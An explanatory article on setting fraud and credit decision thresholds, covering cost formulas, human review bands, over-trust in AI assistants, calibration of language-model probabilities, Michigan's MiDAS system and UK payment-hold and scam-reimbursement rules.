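Suppose a payment has a probability *p* of being fraudulent. A false positive costs the bank *F*, which includes the lost business and ideally the harm to the customer. A missed fraud costs *M*. On average, letting the payment through costs *pM*, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to

block when *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

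If a false positive costs $100 and a missed fraud costs $1,000, the bank should block a payment once its probability of fraud reaches 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9.1%. A payment at that threshold is ten times as likely to be honest as fraudulent, but missing a fraud costs ten times as much as blocking an honest payment.

The threshold depends on the size of the payment. If the bank loses the whole amount in a fraud and *F* stays at $100, it should block a $50 payment only when the probability of fraud is above 67%, but a $10,000 payment when it is above 1%. A bank that uses one threshold for all payments will be too strict with small ones or too lenient with large ones.

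In lending, *p* is the probability of default, *F* is the profit lost by refusing a good borrower and *M* is the loss when a borrower defaults. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed credit-risk system that uses a conventional model, predicts default when the probability is at least 23%. This would be the right threshold for refusing applicants if a default cost the lender about 3.3 times what a good loan earned. *CredWise* also labels applicants below 15% low risk and those at 30% or above high risk, but does not present these bands as an industry standard. A lender with different costs would need different thresholds.

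### Adding a reviewer

A reviewer gives the bank a third option. Suppose a review costs *r*, and the reviewer recognises a share *s* of the frauds and clears a share *t* of the good payments. The average cost of each option is then:

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Let the payment through | *pM* |
| Block it | (1 − *p*)*F* |
| Review it | *r* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*)*F* |

The cost of a review includes the reviewer's time, the frauds they miss and the good payments they wrongly stop. Setting this equal to the cost of letting the payment through gives the bottom of the review band, and setting it equal to the cost of blocking gives the top:

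bottom = (*r* + (1 − *t*)*F*) ÷ (*sM* + (1 − *t*)*F*)

top = (*tF* − *r*) ÷ (*tF* + (1 − *s*)*M*)

Suppose a review costs $5, and the reviewer recognises 80% of frauds and clears 90% of good payments. The review band then runs from 1.9% (15 ÷ 810) to 29.3% (85 ÷ 290). Having a reviewer raises the threshold for automatic blocking from 9.1% to 29.3%, but the bank also checks many payments that it would otherwise have let through.

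These figures support conservative thresholds only up to a point. With the costs above, it would be a mistake to let software act alone only when it is at least 90% sure, as some people would. For a payment with a 60% chance of fraud, blocking costs $40 on average and a review costs $129, mostly because the reviewer misses one fraud in five. A 90% threshold would make sense if the reviewer caught about 99.6% of frauds, or if a false positive cost about $2,060, twice as much as a missed fraud. A bank might well assign that cost to wrongly closing someone's only account, but probably not to delaying a legitimate card payment.

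Setting a very high threshold for blocking makes the bank rely more on its reviewers, because they have to catch the frauds that the software no longer stops.

### When the reviewer defers

Now suppose a language model assists the reviewer and labels every case in the band as fraud. The reviewer accepts the label half the time and judges independently the other half. They now catch 90% of frauds, because they catch all of them when they defer and 80% when they don't. But they clear only 45% of good payments, because they clear none when they defer.

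The band shrinks to between 6.3% and 27.6%. The table shows the average cost per payment at different probabilities of fraud.

| Probability of fraud | Let through | Block | Independent reviewer | Reviewer who defers half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $99 | $17 | $60 |
| 5% | $50 | $95 | $25 | $62 |
| 20% | $200 | $80 | $53 | $69 |
| 40% | $400 | $60 | $91 | $78 |

At 5%, reviewing the payment was the cheapest option, but a review now costs more than letting the payment through. If the reviewer always defers, a review costs $5 more than blocking, whatever the probability, because the payment is still blocked after someone has spent time on it.

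Deference changes the bottom of the band much more than the top, where the thresholds for automatic blocking are close (27.6% and 29.3%). A bank that looked only at automatic blocking could therefore underestimate the effect of over-trust, because customers wrongly stopped by reviewers don't count as automatic blocks. In the queue of 1,079 alerts described earlier, an independent reviewer would wrongly stop about 100 of the 999 honest customers, while one who deferred half the time would stop about 550.

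An assistant that labels every payment legitimate has the opposite effect. If reviewers defer to it half the time, they miss 60% of the frauds they see, and the band runs from 2.5% to 12.9%, so the bank should block far more payments automatically.

Both assistants are extreme cases because their verdicts carry no information. If the assistant had the error rates of the FAA Framework on its first dataset, deferring half the time would widen the band to between 1.2% and 44%, because following an accurate assistant improves the reviewer's decisions. This assumes that the assistant stays as accurate on the uncertain cases in the band, which is optimistic. Whether deferring is over-trust depends on how accurate the assistant is on the cases people review, so the bank has to measure that accuracy before it sets its thresholds.

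### How good a reviewer has to be

A review band is worthwhile only if reviewing is cheaper than both alternatives for at least some payments. The benefit is greatest at the original 9.1% threshold, where letting a payment through and blocking it cost the same. At that point, a review saves money if

*r* < (*s* + *t* − 1) × *FM* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If *s* + *t* is 1 or less, the reviewer is no better than chance, and no review is worth paying for. With the costs above, the independent reviewer is worth up to about $64 per case, and the one who defers half the time is worth up to about $32. At $5 a review, the band disappears once the reviewer accepts the always-"fraud" verdict about 92% of the time.

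Reviewers' average accuracy may be the wrong figure to use here, because a conservative policy sends them the hard cases. In Jansen and colleagues' car-loan experiment, underwriters did about as well as the automated system on simple loans and much worse on complex ones. Suppose that, on hard cases, a reviewer recognises only 60% of frauds and clears only 50% of good payments. The band then covers only 8.5% to 10%, which is hardly worth operating.

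The reviewer needs to do better than that on these cases, usually by learning something that isn't in the model's data. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) show how much missing facts can matter. They wrote rules that decide whether imaginary companies default, then turned each company into a short credit memo. When the memo stated all eight of the main factors, even the best possible predictor would have been wrong on 2.6% of the companies. Leaving out the company's cash buffer raised this to 10.8%, and also leaving out the debt it would soon have to repay raised it to 16.7%. No model could do better from the memo alone, but a loan officer who asked the company about its cash could.

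### Why the probabilities have to be right

In these calculations, *p* is the actual chance of fraud, so the thresholds work only if the model's scores are well calibrated. Suppose only 10% of the payments scored at 30% are fraudulent. The bank would block these payments at an average cost of $90 each, when a review would have cost $34.

Researchers often measure calibration by grouping cases by stated probability, comparing the stated probability with the actual rate in each group, and averaging the gaps. An error of 0.12 means the stated probabilities differ from the actual rates by 12 percentage points on average. The bottom of the review band (1.9%) and the threshold without a reviewer (9.1%) are only 7.2 points apart, so a model with such an error could easily put low-risk payments on the wrong side of either cutoff.

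Conventional models can have this problem too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a credit-scoring system in which a language model writes the explanation. The calibration error of its scores was 0.117, above the project's own limit of 0.05, and the scores were overconfident in the low-risk range where most applicants fall. This was partly because the training method deliberately distorted the probabilities to rank risky applicants better. The error carries over into the high, moderate or low risk band, which is shown to the loan officer and included in the language model's instructions. The officer could therefore read a well-written explanation of an incorrect risk level.

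Calibration may also be worst where a bank most needs it. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (2026) tested a fraud detector in ten settings of varying difficulty. The detector's calibration error was at most 0.09 in settings where it separated fraudulent from honest cases very well, but between 0.18 and 0.37 where it separated them less well. In those harder settings, it could be confidently wrong. A threshold that a bank tests on easy, familiar frauds may therefore fail on new ones.

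The bank needs a model that is well calibrated and also separates risky cases from safe ones. About 21% of the companies in *ProbabilityBench* default, so a model that gave every company a 21% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would put every applicant on the same side of any threshold.

### How far to believe a language model's percentage

A language model can give a percentage when asked, but there is still little direct evidence on how well these percentages match outcomes in fraud and credit work. Gabani found no calibration evidence in any of the 18 fraud and investigation sources surveyed, though some newer studies help fill this gap.

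A real borrower either defaults or doesn't, so nobody can say whether a stated 12% was correct for that borrower. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using imaginary companies and rules that give each one's exact probability of default. One memo describes a healthcare business in a recession with strong cash flow but limited access to refinancing, and its exact default probability is 12.3%. The researchers gave 16 models 25 example memos with their outcomes, then asked for probabilities on 900 new memos that left out the cash buffer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic, came closest to the exact probabilities on credit risk. However, its estimates may still not be accurate enough to set a threshold by, and real applications are messier than memos built from fixed phrases.

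Giving a model more examples doesn't reliably help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did better on the credit memos when it was given more past cases. But in a similar test of predicting whether academic papers would be accepted, its error roughly doubled as the number of examples rose from zero to 50.

Results from real credit data are much worse, though they come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested four models on 31 datasets without showing them any examples. The table gives their results on a set of German credit records. The ranking score is the chance that the model correctly orders two randomly chosen cases, one from each group, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

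| Model | Ranking score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.44 | 0.21 |

None of these models could rank the applicants, so no choice of threshold would have made their scores useful. German credit was among their worst datasets, and GPT-4o did much better on most of the others. But a model's performance on one task was little help in predicting its performance on another, even with the same data. A bank can't assume that a model that estimates incomes well will also predict defaults well.

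Other research from 2026 tested models' confidence on general questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average, as people's does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang et al., 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. A bank that picks its model by accuracy alone may therefore get less reliable probabilities than another model would give.

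### Models built to give probabilities

Some companies now sell "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of text, so that other software can act on the probabilities. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested several of these models on tasks such as spotting phishing emails and rating the urgency of support tickets, but not on payments or loans. No model was well calibrated on all the questions. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, was usually underconfident, while another was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong.

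Several of their findings about Jev matter for thresholds:

- When one kind of mistake cost more than the other, choosing the cheapest action from Jev's probabilities could cost more than simply taking its most likely answer. The threshold formula relies on exactly this kind of calculation.
- Rewording the rule for setting a ticket's priority, without changing its meaning, moved Jev's accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. An employee who tidied up a bank's instructions could therefore make its thresholds wrong.
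- When the researchers removed a fact so that two priority levels fitted equally well, Jev still gave its preferred level 89% on average. A review band would probably miss such cases, because the model doesn't register that it lacks the information to decide.

On the other hand, Jev's confidence was a good indicator of which of its answers were most likely to be wrong. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found that on tasks a model did well, its predictions tended to be more accurate when its scores were more extreme, even if the scores themselves were badly off. Many models consistently overestimated or underestimated risk, which a bank can correct if it knows the real outcomes.

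This suggests that a bank should use a model's percentage only to rank cases, and should measure the actual risk itself. It could group past cases by score, find the true fraud rate in each group, and block automatically only from the score at which that rate passes 29.3%. It would need about 320 cases with similar scores to measure a rate near 29% to within five percentage points, and about 2,900 to measure a rate near 1.9% to within half a point. It would have to repeat this whenever the model or its instructions changed. Lenders would have more trouble at the high-risk end of the scale, because they don't know whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

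A bank could also have a conventional model estimate the probability of default. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Prahallad, 2026) compared methods for predicting which credit card customers would default. A conventional model had a ranking score of 0.79, against 0.72 for a language model that saw a few examples. Telling the language model to imitate a conventional model made no significant difference, but adding the conventional model's probability to its instructions raised its score to 0.78. With that probability, the language model ranked customers about as well as the conventional model and caught more of the defaults.

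It also seems unwise to let the language model choose the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers on academic questions. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, since a higher penalty doesn't make a question harder. But the models also failed to decline more questions. If a bank tells its assistant to be careful because false positives are expensive, the assistant's decisions may not change, so the bank should calculate the threshold outside the model.

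### Money-laundering alerts

Banks also have to look for customers who are laundering money. Fixed rules produce many alerts, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss each one, keep watching the customer, or escalate the case for investigation. Continued watching is a kind of middle band between dismissal and escalation.

In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) compared several ways of making this decision. In their full method, software first collects evidence about an alert, including the bank's policies, the customer's records, the transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends a decision. It must cite evidence for each claim and list any evidence that is missing or contradicts the recommendation. Another program checks the citations and figures and sends mistakes back for correction. Finally, the system removes or changes an important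 piece of evidence to see whether the recommendation changes as it should.

The table gives each method's precision and recall for escalated alerts. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The last two columns convert the results into numbers of alerts.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Missed, per 100 suspicious alerts | Needless escalations, per 100 suspicious alerts |
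|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 22 | 355 |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 40 | 134 |
| Conventional model using account statistics | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 34 | 91 |
| Conventional model using links between accounts | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 29 | 83 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 27 | 76 |
| Full method | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 25 | 67 |

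The full method had the best F1, and the language model alone did worse than both conventional models. But F1 doesn't account for what each mistake costs. The language model alone has a better F1 than the fixed rules, but it misses 18 more suspicious alerts in every 100. If missing a suspicious alert costs more than about 12 times as much as a needless escalation, the fixed rules are the better choice of the two. They would beat the full method only if a missed alert cost nearly 100 times as much.

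The evidence requirements also made the written reasons more reliable. With the full method, 98% of citations referred to evidence that existed, compared with 62% for the language model alone. Errors in amounts and dates fell from 11% to 3%. An analyst who reads the full method's output is therefore less likely to see a persuasive argument that has no evidence behind it.

The results come from synthetic data, although the main dataset of 20,000 alerts imitates a real bank's records. Torres and colleagues did not name the language models or involve human analysts. Their system gives a confidence level with each recommendation, but they did not test whether those levels were calibrated. The study therefore supports making a language model work from evidence, but it does not justify a bank automatically dismissing alerts when the model's stated confidence is 95%.

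Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, got a similar result with scam messages. When ChatGPT-4 could consult labelled examples of scams, the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flagged fell from 17.2% to 3.5%, and the share of scams it missed fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. They suggest that this also improves calibration, but they did not measure calibration. The results are preliminary, and these scam messages were synthetic too.

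### Who gets the reviewers' time

The review band calculated above assumes that the bank can hire enough people to review every payment in it. If the bank can't, it should review the payments for which a review saves most. These are the payments near 9.1%, where choosing between blocking and allowing is hardest. In the worked example, a bank that had time only for reviews that each saved at least $40 would narrow its band to between 6.8% and 15.5%.

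A bank short of reviewers should therefore approve and block more payments automatically. Keeping the blocking threshold high while the queue grows would protect customers less, since rushed reviewers are likely to make more mistakes.

Some systems decide case by case whether a model or a person should handle it. In the simplest version, called rejection learning, the model hands over any case it is too uncertain about. Another version, called learning to defer, also accounts for how well the person is likely to do. It would send an uncertain payment to an analyst who can phone the cardholder, but not to one who could only guess. To learn how well reviewers do, a system needs many records of their decisions, and most methods need several people's decisions on the same cases, which banks rarely have.

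In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) built a public dataset for testing such systems. They started with the Bank Account Fraud dataset, which contains a million synthetic bank account applications generated from a real bank's anonymised records, and added the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the details of the application and, for many analysts, on a conventional model's score. No real analysts took part, and the system does not use a language model.

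The model refuses 5% of honest applicants at a threshold of 0.051. That threshold is right, by the formula for a bank without reviewers, if missing a fraud costs about 18.6 times as much as refusing an honest applicant. Alves and colleagues used this ratio to combine the two kinds of mistake into a single loss.

In their simplest arrangement, software refused the 5% of applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to randomly chosen analysts until the analysts ran out of time, and accepted the rest. The loss depended on which analysts were on the team:

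| Who decided | Loss |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
| Model and standard simulated analysts | about 740 |
| Model and simulated analysts who lean heavily on its score | about 815 |

Both teams did better than the model alone, but the team that relied on its score provided only about three fifths as much benefit as the other. The researchers set how much these analysts relied on the score, so the result can't show how much real analysts rely on it. It shows that over-trust can remove a large part of a review band's benefit and still leave the bank better off than with no reviewers.

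Sending more cases to people made little difference. With a mixed team of analysts, the loss was around 750 whether they could review up to 20% of applications or up to 50%. The loss doesn't include the analysts' pay, so the 50% limit would have been clearly worse for a real bank.

Alves and colleagues also tried to predict which analyst would make the fewest mistakes on each application. With the mixed team, this produced losses of about 765 to 790, worse than random assignment. They suspect their system had too few examples of fraud to learn from. It worked better with some teams whose mistakes were easier to predict. For the analysts who relied on the model's score, planning a whole batch of assignments together reduced the loss to about 783 when they could review half the applications. Assigning the same cases one at a time raised it to about 900, almost as high as with no analysts.

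The effect of review on fairness to older applicants depended on the team of analysts and on how the system assigned cases. When the model decided alone, honest applicants in the age group that fared worse were about three times as likely to be refused as those in the other group. With the mixed team, the ratio rose to about 3.4 under random assignment, but fell to about 2.8 when the system planned whole batches and analysts could review half the applications. With the analysts who relied on the model's score, it fell to between 2.6 and 2.7 even under random assignment. Models trained on this dataset tend to raise more false alarms about people aged 50 and over, and a threshold based only on average costs does not correct that.

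A bank that wants to use learning to defer with a language-model assistant would need records of decisions that reviewers made after seeing its advice. Decisions they made without the assistant would show how good they are on their own, but not how often they would follow its mistakes. The bank could measure that by planting errors in some of the assistant's reports, then use the results to estimate *s* and *t* separately for cases where the assistant is right and cases where it is wrong.

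## Automatic blocking compared with flagging for review

The threshold formula treats every false positive as equally harmful, but the harm varies a great deal. A declined card payment may take a customer a minute on the phone to resolve, while a frozen account can stop them from receiving wages or paying rent. The loss from a missed fraud also varies, depending on whether the bank can recover the money.

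Both costs depend on what the bank does with a suspicious payment before anyone reviews it. The evidence comes from rule-based systems and from industry totals that don't distinguish between types of software, so it doesn't show how language models would change the results.

### Holding a payment or releasing it

Banks either hold a flagged payment until a person has reviewed it (flag-and-hold) or let it through and review it afterwards (flag-and-release). Holding a rent payment past its due date affects the customer in much the same way as blocking it.

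| | Block | Flag and hold | Flag and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Stops the payment at once | Stops it at once, for hours or days | Does not slow it |
| If nobody acts | The payment fails | The payment waits, until a deadline if there is one | The payment stands |
| Undoing a mistake | The customer can try again, but may have missed a deadline | The bank can release the money, but perhaps too late | The bank can seldom recover the money |
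| Who bears most of the risk | Honest customers | Honest customers | Fraud victims, or the bank if it must reimburse them |
| What the customer learns | That the payment failed, but not always why | That the payment is late, but not always why | Often nothing until the money has gone |

The default outcome for a flagged payment matters most when reviewers fall behind. A payment held with no deadline gradually becomes a blocked one, and a payment released but never reviewed is in effect approved. A bank can therefore have a person nominally in charge of every case even though most are decided by default.

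Customers can contest a decision only if they know about it and know the reason. A block is at least visible, which gives an honest customer a chance to complain. (Data-protection law may give them further rights when software decides alone.)

### The case for stopping payments at once

Britain's Faster Payments system moves money between banks almost instantly, and criminals then pass stolen money through "mule" accounts, which receive it and send it on. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), found that victims' banks and payment firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable scam claims, and got some or all of the money back in 28% of cases. A reviewer who spots a fraud soon after the payment is released would probably recover more, because these figures include scams that victims reported late,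 but much of the money would still be gone.

Stopping payments early also prevents a lot of fraud. UK Finance (2026), the banking industry's trade association, reports that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal. Criminals still stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud of all kinds. The prevention figure doesn't show how many legitimate payments the banks also stopped.

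Automatic blocking suits unauthorised fraud, in which someone else uses the account, for example with a stolen card, because the real customer never wanted the payment and can usually confirm this quickly. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a criminal persuades the customer to send the money. The customer has the right password, confirms the payment and may argue with anyone who tries to stop it.

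Blocking a payment may only delay an authorised scam, because a customer who still trusts the fraudster can pay through another bank. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to talk to customers directly to get them to reconsider, which some called "breaking the spell". For these scams, the strongest argument is for a short hold and a phone call, since talking to the customer protects them more than refusing the payment.

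### What a wrong freeze costs

Holding a genuine payment can do serious damage. Payment firms were especially worried about business customers, for whom a delay can disrupt payroll, supplies or a property purchase. A consumer group told Frontier Economics about a scam victim with very limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking, so account freezes and delays were especially harmful. Another customer reportedly lost access to online banking after a £13 payment, although that may have been an isolated case.

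One firm said it concentrated its checks on customers likely to fall for scams, such as older people with large balances and little technical knowledge. This is a sensible way to catch scams, but it means the people who most need protection will also suffer many of the mistaken holds.

Official figures on these mistakes are poor. Payment firms did not give Frontier Economics comparable data on how often they held payments, how many alerts were false or how many genuine payments they delayed. There also seems to be no official count of how many accounts British banks have wrongly frozen.

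According to Today in the Markets' *'Debanking' complaints to UK financial ombudsman surge*, the Financial Ombudsman Service received nearly 3,900 complaints about closed accounts in one year, 44% more than the year before. The ombudsman, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, ruled for the customer in 36% of its decisions. The 36% isn't the error rate for closures, because many customers never complain and banks also close accounts for reasons other than fraud.

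Complaints from fraud victims are much more common. The ombudsman received 31,300 complaints about fraud and scams in 2025, about 20,000 of them from people who had authorised a payment, according to MoneyAge's *31,300 complaints sent to Ombudsman in 2025*. Frontier Economics also found relatively few complaints about delays and judged that there was limited risk of people losing access to banking. But someone whose payment arrives two days late has less reason to go to an ombudsman than someone who has lost their savings, so these numbers probably understate the harm caused by holds.

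### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

The largest official comparison of automatic decisions with decisions involving staff concerns unemployment benefits. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, a computer system but not a language model, to identify fraud and assess penalties. The system decided some cases alone, and the agency referred others to an investigator.

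The agency later reviewed 62,784 cases in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

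(News reports often quote an error rate of 93%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that figure when the state had reviewed only some of the cases.)

The agency did not assign cases at random, and the two groups probably differed from the start, so we can't conclude from the error rates of 85% and 44% that adding an investigator halved the errors. Government Technology reports that the computer decided cases going back as far as 2007. These older cases were harder to work on, partly because staff had to use data converted from an earlier system.

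The cases with an investigator also drew on more information. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes them as involving both staff and contact with the claimant. The lower error rate may therefore come from asking the accused person for an explanation, rather than from better judgement about the same evidence.

The 44% may also make the investigators look worse than they were. The review covered only the 22,589 cases that ended in a penalty, so it left out every case in which an investigator cleared someone. The 44% is the share of penalties they let through that were wrong, and the review doesn't show how many false accusations they stopped.

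The agency also says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 85% and 44% are therefore best read as the shares of fraud findings that the agency could not support when it reviewed them, not as the shares of people who did nothing wrong.

### Why investigators still got so many cases wrong

The agency published the reasons for its reversals partway through the review, when it had looked at 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives this breakdown:

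| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| The agency had information that arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| The claimant had not been overpaid | 5% |
| A hearing sent the case back | 0.5% |

The averaging rule could make an honest person look guilty. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost their job and claimed benefits for the other nine weeks. The rule spreads the wages over the whole quarter, at $400 a week, so the person appears to have hidden $400 of earnings in each week of the claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice.

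An investigator who applied the same rule would get the same wrong answer, however carefully they worked. Staff may have been following the agency's policy rather than over-trusting the computer. A bank has the same weakness if its reviewers check a language model's report against the same mistaken fraud rule the model used.

The averaging rule doesn't explain every reversal. Apart from the findings it reversed because of averaging, the agency reversed about 20% of its findings. Staff should have caught some of those mistakes, such as fraud findings against people who had not been overpaid.

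The people accused also had trouble defending themselves. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that a state audit found the agency needed to explain its accusations better. Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant named Martin, whose employer paid every two weeks. Martin reported half of each payment as a week's income, but the employer reported the actual pay for each week, and the computer treated the mismatch as fraud. An early phone call might have settled the case, but Martin took a year and a half to win it and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

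Correcting mistakes on this scale took years. In August 2017 the agency was still refunding more than $20.8 million, and the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) reports that the people affected waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement.

Michigan stopped letting a computer decide unemployment fraud cases alone in August 2015, but complaints continued after human review became mandatory. In Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021), a lawyer who represents claimants said that people still called every day with similar problems. That is one lawyer's impression, but a later audit, described by Michigan Capitol Confidential, found that about 800,000 fraud investigations were open in December 2022 and that the agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may have been fraudulent,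 since the pandemic attracted a lot of benefit fraud, but an honest claimant who was still unpaid was no better off than one whom a computer had refused.

### Britain's limit on how long a bank can hold a payment

British law gives some held payments a deadline. Banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has let them take longer over some domestic payments if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. For a payment that a customer orders on a Monday, the rules work like this:

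1. By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have established its grounds for suspicion.
2. Also by the end of Tuesday, it must tell the customer about the delay, the reasons and anything the customer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
3. It can then hold the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or someone else who can help, such as the police.
4. By the end of Friday at the latest, it must pay or refuse.

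The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) explains how firms should use this power in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). An unusual payment isn't necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes make one. A model that measures only how far a payment departs from past behaviour therefore gives the bank a reason to look further, but not automatically to hold the money.

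If the delay makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the bank has to cover the resulting charges and interest. It doesn't have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment. The customer also can't spend the money while the bank holds it.

These rules fix some of the problems in Michigan, because the customer learns the reason early and nobody can leave the case in a queue for years. But they don't ensure the bank makes the right decision on Friday.

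False alarms are probably very common. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), an official check on the government's cost estimates, gives a range of 2.7 million to 16.4 million payments that raise a potential fraud alert, presumably per year. Frontier Economics counted about 35,000 scam payments a month, or 420,000 a year. Even if all of these raised an alert, they would make up only about 3% to 16% of alerts. Some of the rest would involve other kinds of fraud, and banks would clear many alerts without using the longer delay.

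The Committee rated the government's plan for monitoring the new power as weak. It also wanted an explanation of whether the government's split between scams and "false flags" came from data or from the industry's judgement. The FCA has since told firms to record the reason for each delay, how long it lasted and whether they completed or refused the payment. No evaluation of the delay power seems to be public yet, so nobody outside the firms can say how often it stops a scam rather than an honest payment.

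### Making banks pay for scams

Britain also changed who bears the cost of a missed scam. Since 7 October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of APP scams up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct an excess of up to £100 and can refuse customers who did not take enough care, though neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. The rules do not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

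Frontier Economics compared scams in the first year of the policy with those in 2023:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams | – | About 21% lower, or £73 million a year |
| Share of losses that firms reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Firms' extra running costs | – | £44–56 million a year |

The PSR (2026) reports a much higher reimbursement rate of 88%, or £316 million over 18 months, because it leaves out claims that firms judged ineligible. Firms rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care.

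The drop in scams is encouraging, but the policy may not have caused all of it. The policy applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Scams fell most at the firms with the highest earlier rates, perhaps because they had the most reason to improve, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Some criminals may have switched to payments the rules don't cover. International scams rose by about 8,700 cases a year, a quarter of the drop in domestic scams.

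UK Finance reports that APP scams grew by 19% in 2025, which seems to contradict the evaluation. UK Finance counts scams when a firm closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts them when the payment happened. Many claims closed in 2025 were for older investment scams. The evaluation measures recent changes better, but it leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, so it can't show whether long-running investment scams have fallen.

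Reimbursement gives banks a strong reason to hold more payments. If a bank releases a £5,000 transfer that turns out to be a scam, it may have to pay £2,500, while delaying an honest transfer may leave it owing only a £12 late fee. If those were the only costs and a hold always stopped a scam, the bank would save money by holding any such transfer with more than about a 0.5% chance of being a scam. The law prevents this by requiring reasonable grounds for a hold, but the financial incentive remains.

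Firms became stricter. One told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another said it held more payments at first, but later resolved them faster and stopped fewer genuine ones. The evaluation found that the policy's benefits exceeded its costs by £17–29 million a year, but did not estimate the monetary cost of delays to honest customers. The PSR plans to hold a formal consultation in December 2026 on changes, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

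### When staff ignore an alert

Flagging creates a written record that the bank had reason to be suspicious. If a reviewer dismisses the alert and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the customer may use that record against the bank. The record matters less for claims under Britain's reimbursement rules, where an eligible victim doesn't have to prove that the bank was careless. American victims of authorised scams have no such general right to reimbursement and may have to sue.

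One such lawsuit alleges that employees of PNC, an American bank, missed warning signs in two transactions made on consecutive days as part of a $390,000 scam, according to PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026). Lawyers Michael Gilfix and Benjamin Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that records of alerts and review decisions may affect disputes over what a bank knew before it released a payment.

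A customer's lawyer could demand the alert log and try to show that the bank was warned while it could still stop the payment. If the log shows that the reviewer closed the alert in 20 seconds without calling the customer, the lawyer could argue that the bank knew about the danger and did nothing. The bank's best defence would be a record of what the reviewer checked and why the payment seemed genuine.

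An alert proves little by itself. Of the 1,079 alerts in the queue described earlier, 93% were false, so a careful reviewer would release most of them. It is also unclear how far courts will accept the argument, since the bank's duty to the customer depends on the law and the type of payment. But a language model could make the record more damaging, because a plain-English warning that a payment resembles a common scam against older people is much harder to explain away than a score of 0.31.

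Fear of lawsuits could improve reviews, but it could also make reviewers too cautious. If the bank might blame an analyst for releasing a payment but never for holding one, the analyst has a good reason to accept every "fraud" verdict. Over-trust would then increase, even though the bank's records looked better.

### The outcomes a bank never sees

When a bank blocks a payment, it usually can't observe what would have happened if it had let the payment through. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the bank's decisions determine which cases get a reliable label.

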